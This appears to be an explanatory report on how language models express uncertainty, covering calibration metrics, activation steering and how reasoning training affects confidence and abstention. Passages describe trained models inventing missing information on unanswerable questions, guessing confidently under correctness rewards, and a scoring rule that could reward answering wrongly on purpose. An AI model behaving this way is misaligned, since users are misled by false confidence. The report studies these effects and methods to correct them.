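# Steering expressed uncertainty, hedging and abstention in reasoning models

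## What expressed uncertainty, calibration and activation steering are

Large language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model can indicate how likely its answer is to be right by writing "probably", giving a percentage or declining to answer. Activation steering is a way to change this behaviour without retraining the model, by editing the numbers that pass between its layers while it generates text. Researchers have become interested in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before their final answer, but many of the basic experiments used models that answer straight away.

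Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model's best candidate is Sydney. (The capital is Canberra.) The reply could take any of these forms:

- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."
- "I'm not sure, but it might be Sydney."
- "Sydney. Confidence: 60%."
- "I don't know."

Expressed uncertainty covers hedging, verbal confidence and abstention. Hedging is wording that signals doubt without a number, such as "I'm not sure" or "might". Verbal confidence is a number or category, such as 60%, that the model states for how likely its answer is to be correct. Abstention is a reply, such as "I don't know", that gives no answer to mark right or wrong. A confident hallucination is a wrong answer with little or no expressed uncertainty.

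The same question can elicit a hedge, an abstention or a confidence rating, depending on the prompt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses short puzzles in which a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and the only clue is that it is not in the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, a model can reply that it "might" be, reply "I don't know", or rate its certainty from 1 to 5. The uncertainty comes from the puzzle, which leaves two boxes possible however much knowledge the model has. Abstention can be the right reply here, and also in the Australian capital example, where the answer exists but the model lacks it.

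Hedging is hard to measure because it doesn't come with a number. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the doubt in an utterance as one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing it. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore scores higher than "Bournemouth". In practice, a second language model reads each answer and assigns the score, so the score also depends on that model.

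Abstention also has no sharp definition. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts any refusal to answer as abstention, including refusals of harmful requests. It also allows for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining for lack of knowledge or information, because a model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may have the relevant knowledge.

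These forms of expressed uncertainty differ from internal uncertainty, which researchers measure from token probabilities, disagreement among sampled answers, or the model's activations. The simplest measure multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. That product might be 0.95 for "Sydney" while the model writes that it is 60% confident. Text generation doesn't force the number a model writes after "Confidence:" to match the probabilities of the tokens before it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore ask researchers to state which signal each evaluation tests.

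### The reasoning trace and the final answer

A reasoning model can express uncertainty in any part of its output. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as (r, a, c), where r is the reasoning trace, a is the answer, and c is the stated confidence. The model generates c last, so it can base its confidence on the reasoning and the answer. This order is a design choice. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after it, because confidence stated first can be based only on the question.

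Doubt in a reasoning trace usually looks different from a hedge in an answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, label the sentences of a trace by function. Their labels include "uncertainty estimation", for sentences that express the model's confidence in its own reasoning, and "backtracking", for sentences that drop one approach for another. A trace on the Australian question might read, "Sydney is the largest city, but I'm not certain it is the capital. Parliament House is in Canberra, so the capital is Canberra." The second step resolves the doubt raised in the first, so a firm final answer is appropriate.

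Some reasoning models also leave a doubt unresolved in the trace and then omit it from the answer. The trace influences the answer, but the model generates the answer as further text and doesn't have to repeat a "maybe" from the trace. Wang and colleagues describe the usual reward in reasoning training as depending only on whether the final answer is correct, which gives the model no reason to keep the hedge. Conversely, an answer may end with a stock disclaimer even though its trace shows no hesitation.

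Some models can run with or without reasoning. Mazzaccara and colleagues, for instance, ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off. Such an experiment tests expressed uncertainty in direct answers but not in reasoning traces, even if the model can produce them.

### Measuring confidence and abstention

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a calibrated model states 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about sixty of them should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single answer such as "Sydney, 60%".

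The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on, each holding answers of similar confidence. They take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The best possible ECE is zero, but the value depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. More seriously, ECE doesn't measure whether confidence differs between right and wrong answers. A model that gives every answer the same confidence gets a perfect ECE if that confidence equals its overall accuracy.

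The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model minimises its expected score only by stating its true probability of being correct. Its weakness is that it combines calibration, discrimination and question difficulty into one number, so a change in the score could come from any of them.

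Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading as a probability. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = Pr(confidence in the correct answer > confidence in the wrong answer)

Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding ten points to every confidence leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't measure whether the confidence values match the model's accuracy.

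Ten invented answers, seven of them correct, show how far the measures can come apart:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven correct, 50% on the three wrong | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1 |

Subtracting 20 points from every confidence in the top row gives the middle row. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves a little, but a user still cannot tell which three answers are wrong. The bottom row has the worst ECE, but it is the only one in which confidence distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. *CALIBER* reports all three measures together for this reason. Steering an overconfident model to sound less sure of everything can likewise improve its ECE without adding any information about which answers to trust.

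These measures need a number for each answer, and abstention supplies none. The standard alternative counts outcomes. With C correct answers, E errors and N questions, in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026):

Coverage = (C + E) / N

Accuracy among answered questions = C / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. It doesn't measure whether the model would have got the skipped questions wrong. Accuracy among answered questions doesn't account for correct answers lost through abstention. It is also undefined for a model that always abstains, because the denominator is zero. Some papers report the complement of this accuracy, E / (C + E), as risk.

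Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of how one figure alone misleads. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched coverage, where each answers the same share of questions. Their argument also applies to claims about hallucination, because withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions answered wrongly without any judgement about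 which answers are doubtful.

### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities have a drawback as a measure of internal uncertainty. A model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" and so look unsure, when it is undecided only about phrasing. Semantic entropy corrects for this by measuring disagreement in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to one question (ten in their main experiments) and put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. They add up the probability P(c) of each cluster c and compute the entropy over clusters:

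SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

A simpler version, for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, sets P(c) to the share of samples in cluster c. If six of ten samples mean Sydney, three mean Canberra and one means Melbourne, the entropy is about 0.90 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, even if their wording varies.

A model that answers Sydney ten times out of ten also has a semantic entropy of zero. The measure detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, but not errors the model makes consistently, such as repeating a common misconception learned from its training data. Ten replies of "I don't know" also score zero, so a low value can mean that the model consistently gives the same answer or that it consistently abstains.

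### The residual stream and linear probes

Sampling ten answers to each question takes about ten times the compute of sampling one, and a reasoning model generates a full trace for every answer. Reading uncertainty from the model's activations avoids this extra sampling, and activations are also what steering changes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector h, that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something removes it. A researcher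 who adds a vector to the stream makes the same kind of change as a layer does.

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that reads a property from h. In the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for it, reduced here to a single property, the prediction is

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and g turns the result into, say, a probability. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records h at a chosen layer and token, labels each case by whether the answer was right, and fits w and b to the labels. The output is then a confidence score that the model never put into words, and AUROC applies to it exactly as it does to a stated percentage. The target can also be semantic entropy, which Ji and colleagues predict from the last token of the question, without drawing samples.

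High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property. For instance, a correctness probe might be detecting how famous the person in the question is. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. And a sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in noise, so researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. To show that the model depends on a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

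### Steering vectors

Steering makes that change by adding a direction to the residual stream. The usual recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects one set of examples that show a behaviour and another set that do not, averages the activations over each, and subtracts:

v = mean of h over examples with the behaviour − mean of h over examples without it

While the model generates text, each chosen activation h becomes

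h' = h + αv

With α = 1, this moves the second set's average activation to the first set's average. A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction. The weights w of a linear probe can also serve as v.

The examples used to compute the vector determine what it represents. Ji and colleagues contrast the questions whose answers scored highest for hedging with those whose answers scored lowest, so their vector represents the wording of direct answers. Venhoff and colleagues use sentences from the reasoning trace. They average the activations over sentences labelled as uncertainty estimation, together with the token just before each one, where the model is about to start expressing doubt. They then subtract the average over the whole dataset. Both procedures yield an "uncertainty" vector, but the two vectors don't necessarily point in the same direction.

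Three settings then control the intervention. The layer determines what kind of information the vector is added to and how much processing follows. Venhoff and colleagues avoid layers where activations mostly reflect the particular tokens, as they do in the earliest layers. For token position, the researcher chooses both where to read the activations used to compute v and where to add v. Ji and colleagues, for example, read from the last token of the question but add the vector at every token. With a reasoning model, adding v only during the trace, only during the answer, or throughout are three different experiments.

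The strength α sets the size and sign of the push. Values of α are hard to compare between papers because the scale of v differs. Ji and colleagues scale v to length 1, so the same α shifts large activations proportionally less than small ones. Venhoff and colleagues scale v to the size of the model's average activation. If α is too large, the activations can fall outside the range that later layers normally handle, and the text may degrade.

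If adding v reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction causally influences it, which a probe alone cannot provide. This does not show how the model produces the behaviour without steering. A difference of means also picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the hedged answers came mostly from questions about obscure people, v will contain obscurity as well as hedging, and steering may have unintended effects. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found on one task or dataset may fail on another. One check is to build v on one set of questions and test it on a different set, as Ji and colleagues do with three collections of trivia and search-engine questions.

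## How reasoning training changes stated confidence and willingness to abstain

Training shapes how a model expresses doubt before any steering vector is applied. Developers mainly use two methods, often together, to turn language models into reasoning models. In supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, often called distillation, the model learns to imitate long traces from a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and answers, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Studies usually compare reasoning models with instruct models, which have learned to follow instructions but not to write long traces.

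Some researchers find that reasoning models state better calibrated confidence than instruct models, while others find that they are more overconfident or abstain less often on questions that have no answer. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in training method, question difficulty, and whether the study measured calibration or abstention.

### Confidence on factual and mathematical questions

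*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. The prompt asked each model to reason its way to an answer, reason about its confidence, and then pick one of ten categories, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The six pairs were tested on six sets of questions, and the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

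On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model from the same family, had an ECE of 0.042. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 72% and 73%, so the lower ECE reflects a change in stated confidence. The instruct model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence categories, while the distilled model used a wider range.

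There are two reasons for caution. Three of the six reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence when asked, so Yoon and colleagues forced them to do so in their reasoning traces. Giving the instruct models a similar two-step prompt didn't change the overall result. The main results tables also give identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. One set is probably a copying error, which makes six comparisons doubtful. The reasoning models still do better in 27 of the other 30.

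To find the cause of the improvement, Yoon and colleagues interrupted traces partway through and asked for an answer and a confidence. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on, but instruct models showed no such trend. Calibration got worse when they removed passages that explored alternatives or backtracked. Instruct models improved without further training when the prompt contained examples of this style. Explicit reasoning about confidence helped only a little.

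*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the two training methods separately. Its 32B comparison uses the same instruct and distilled models, plus Skywork-OR1-32B, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning on mathematics to the distilled model. All three models reasoned step by step before answering and stating their confidence. In the table, AIME contains mathematics competition problems, LiveBench contains logic puzzles, and SimpleQA and FreshQA contain short factual questions. The last column shows the number of factual questions each model left unanswered.

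| 32B model | ECE, AIME | ECE, LiveBench | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, FreshQA | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.752 | 0.472 | 0.623 | 0.438 | 2,492 |
| Distilled | 0.240 | 0.152 | 0.702 | 0.483 | 76 |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.074 | 0.624 | 0.442 | 63 |

Distillation greatly reduced ECE on mathematics and logic, and reinforcement learning reduced it further. On factual questions, distillation raised ECE and reinforcement learning brought it back to about the instruct model's level. Reinforcement learning helped much less at 14B, where ECE on SimpleQA was 0.625 for the instruct model, 0.719 after distillation and 0.705 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning models aren't always worse calibrated on factual questions, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515).

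Much of the calibration gain on AIME comes from better answers. The instruct model solved 10% of the problems and the distilled model solved 66%. Adding a model's ECE to its accuracy gives an upper limit on its average confidence, which is 85% for the instruct model and 90% for the distilled one. The distilled model may therefore have been just as confident as the instruct model, but better calibrated because it was right more often. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 5% to 7%, which left the distilled model overconfident.

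Difficulty probably also explains why the two studies, using the same pair of models, found opposite effects of distillation on factual questions. The distilled model answered 73% of TriviaQA correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues observed that it rarely states a confidence below 55%. Such a model can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA it would have an ECE of nearly 0.5 even if it stated 55% for every answer.

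The set-ups also differed. Yoon and colleagues made sure every response contained an answer, whereas Zeng and colleagues let models decline and measured factual calibration only on the questions each model attempted. The instruct model declined far more questions than the distilled model, so the two models' ECE figures cover different questions. If the instruct model skipped the questions it was least likely to get right, it would look better calibrated in this comparison than it is.

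*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the true probability for any guess. For the one-year range, the 11 models stated 34.2% confidence on average when the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

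The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their stated probabilities also correlated more strongly with the true probabilities, averaging 0.94 against 0.48. However, reasoning training is only one possible explanation, because the groups contain different models, with GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the reasoning group and Llama 3.1 8B in the chat group. The models may also have seen the public life tables in training. Michael and colleagues had to discard 54 responses because they contained hedges such as "maybe" where the scoring needed a definite reply.

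### Longer traces and higher reasoning effort

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and vary how long it reasons. Podolak and Verma (2025) did this in *Read Your Own Mind*, using R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions. They cut off the reasoning when it reached a token budget, and appended "Wait" to make the model continue if it stopped early. With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.56). A budget of 100 to 500 tokens raised AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%.

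Reasoning can make confidence scores better at separating correct from incorrect answers even when accuracy barely changes. On fact-retrieval questions, a 200-token reasoning budget raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers without reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the same questions. Podolak and Verma suggest that a long trace works somewhat like repeated sampling because it brings up alternative answers for the model to consider. A separate model that read only the trace could reconstruct similar confidence scores.

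The model was still overconfident after longer reasoning. Its average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while its confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%. A user could rank the answers by confidence but couldn't take the percentages literally. The experiment has no instruct model for comparison, so it measures the effect of using the trace, not the effect of the training that produced it.

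Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a different task in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess whether the reports' expert authors had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. As the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of expert confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On similar judgements about whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

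These figures are the model's estimates of the experts' confidence. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask the model how likely its own guesses were to be right, so it could overestimate the experts' confidence on every statement and still correctly rate its own guesses as unreliable. The experiment does show that more reasoning can make a judgement worse. Accuracy also peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget and fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, which suggests that missing evidence limited the model more than lack of reasoning did.

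*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three levels of reasoning effort. The models estimated 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and gave each estimate a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort produced wider ranges but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value overall. More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

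Reasoning length has no fixed effect on calibration. Longer reasoning helped most when a model started with no reasoning trace and researchers measured how well its confidence ranked its answers. It did little for estimates of obscure statistics, where a longer trace may give the model no new information about how wrong its estimates are.

### Abstention on unanswerable questions

The evidence on abstention is more consistent. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its drug dose. Others have a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

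Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruct models they were built from. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces turned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into s1.1-32B. On average, abstention recall was 24% lower in the reasoning models. It was lower even on math and science problems with essential context removed, although reasoning training had made the models more accurate on the answerable versions. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

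A smaller language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It also counted expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstentions, so the drop may include less hedging as well as fewer replies of "I don't know". The F1 score, which unlike recall penalises unnecessary abstention, showed the same trend.

Reinforcement learning lowers abstention too. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention recall rose during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. On questions with missing context, it dropped sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions.

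Zeng and colleagues extend this to questions that do have answers. On factual questions, distillation removed nearly all of the 32B model's abstentions and cut the 14B model's from 1,136 to 102. Later reinforcement learning made little difference, but distillation had left few abstentions for it to remove. Since accuracy barely changed, most of the extra answers must have been wrong.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, rewarding correct answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the trained models on unanswerable questions, including competition problems that another model had altered by deleting a condition or making one ambiguous.

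After training, the four models declined at most 2% of the altered problems. On a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, three models declined at most 9% and one declined 16%. Shi and colleagues report that the training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%.

Reasoning models often express doubt in their traces even when they answer firmly. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the trace as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still finished with a definitive answer. Including the trace also caused more false alarms, especially with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubt in a trace may therefore come from the reasoning style rather than show that the model has recognised the question as unanswerable.

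Kirichenko and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved s1.1's accuracy but not its abstention. As they raised its reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, abstention recall stayed about the same on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. The distilled Llama model showed the same trend, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

### Why a correctness reward encourages guessing

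Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 5%.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, change this by subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer and keeping the reward for abstention at 0. The expected reward for answering becomes

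p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to about 91% with λ = 10 and about 99% with λ = 100. Setting λ to zero restores the usual reward and removes the threshold.

A correctness reward depends only on the answer, so a model gets the same reward for "Sydney, 60%" as for "Sydney, 99%". Training therefore lets stated confidence drift in either direction, whereas it directly discourages abstention. This could explain why studies consistently find less abstention after such training while their results on calibration vary.

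Telling a model that wrong answers are penalised is no substitute for training it with that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, and their abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty grew. Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a prompt that described the kinds of question to decline, perhaps because a model can recognise a false premise, for example, without estimating its own chance of being right.

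### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the correctness reward, so that the model also earns more for stating accurate confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

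A model that is right with probability p can expect

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being correct. If p is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. A model that states its true probability earns p² on average, which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

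Not every proper scoring rule works here. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score has no lower limit and can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Under that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, which removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

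Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared the two rewards and then tested the models on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
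| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right. Its final ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.5, the same figures a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, which could already reason before the extra training. A correctness reward lowered its ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.315 and raised it on general questions from 0.469 to 0.515.

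Damani and colleagues trained two models on the same questions with the same algorithm, and both write a trace before answering. Only the model trained with the Brier term also practised analysing its uncertainty and stating a confidence. Its ECE was much lower, which shows that learning to reason doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Reinforcement learning that scores only correctness harms calibration, most clearly outside the training tasks. It also harms abstention, as does distillation, probably because the example traces used in distillation nearly always end in an answer.

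However, the Brier term doesn't train a model to abstain. The expected reward p² is never below zero, so a doubtful answer with low confidence always gets at least as much reward as no answer. A user or another program still has to decide which answers to discard.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is algebraically the same as the RLCR reward. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also tested whether rescaling the untrained model's confidence would work as well as training. The best rescaling method reduced ECE from 0.357 to 0.166 but left more than half of the wrong answers with confidence above 50%. The trained model had an ECE of 0.036 on the same test, and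 only 3.2% of its wrong answers had confidence above 50%.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker in its trace whenever a step seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

or when p is below 4/7, about 57%. Over six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38% to 59%. The model first used the marker at points spread throughout its responses, often early enough for another system to look up a fact before the answer. About two in five wrong answers still came without it.

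A calibration reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models and found that fewer than 5% gave a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. They prove that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model produces that value less often. If a model almost always gives 95%, training does little to reinforce 30%, even when 30% would score well.

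CalibSFT adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the success rate for that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 are correct, the success rate is 0.4, so correct responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, and the average target is still 0.4. CalibSFT then balances the examples so that the model trains on low, medium and high confidence targets equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

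CalibSFT followed by RLCR gave Qwen3-8B an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on general questions, compared with 0.145 and 0.312 for RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved the ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods. In Gemma4-E2B, a small Google model from 2026, it reduced average ECE from 0.234 to 0.125. Without the reinforcement learning stage, CalibSFT improved Qwen3-8B's ECE on general questions from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. This means the model's overall level of confidence became more accurate, but its confidence on individual answers became less useful for identifying the wrong ones.

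### Rewarding abstention

Shi and colleagues restored abstention by replacing 10% of the mathematics problems in the training data with unanswerable versions and rewarding "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 90% of unanswerable test problems, compared with 2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9%, although this training covered only mathematics. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to abstain on mathematics.

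Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell only slightly, by up to 5 percentage points on most test sets, though it fell by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The gain on factual questions is harder to judge because the eight test sets include no answerable factual questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would get a perfect score.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with the penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at one stage of training, but later on only 10% of them, while still abstaining on more than 95% of hard ones. With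 λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

Results on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B show the price of caution:

| Penalty λ in training | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the errors and reduced correct answers by one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each further error avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error is much worse than a missed answer, which is what a penalty of 10 specifies.

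These abstentions were far from random. The model with λ = 10 declined 34% of the problems, answered 2.75% of all problems wrongly, and was 95.8% accurate on the questions it answered. Withholding 34% of the λ = 0 model's answers at random would have left about 7.5% of all problems answered wrongly and wouldn't have changed its accuracy on answered questions.

Mohamadi and colleagues also compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained in the style of RLCR that abstained when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation did better at every penalty above zero. The confidence-based model is more flexible, because a user can change its threshold after training, whereas Reinforced Hesitation builds one threshold into the model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by training a single model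 with the penalty stated in its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for one penalty each.

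## How models represent confidence before they state it

Training with a calibration reward changes a model's weights, while steering keeps them fixed and uses whatever confidence signals are already in the activations. What a steering vector can do therefore depends on when those signals form, where they are located and whether they track correctness. Most of the evidence comes from models that answered and rated their own confidence without a reasoning trace. The main exception is Mistral AI's reasoning model Magistral Small.

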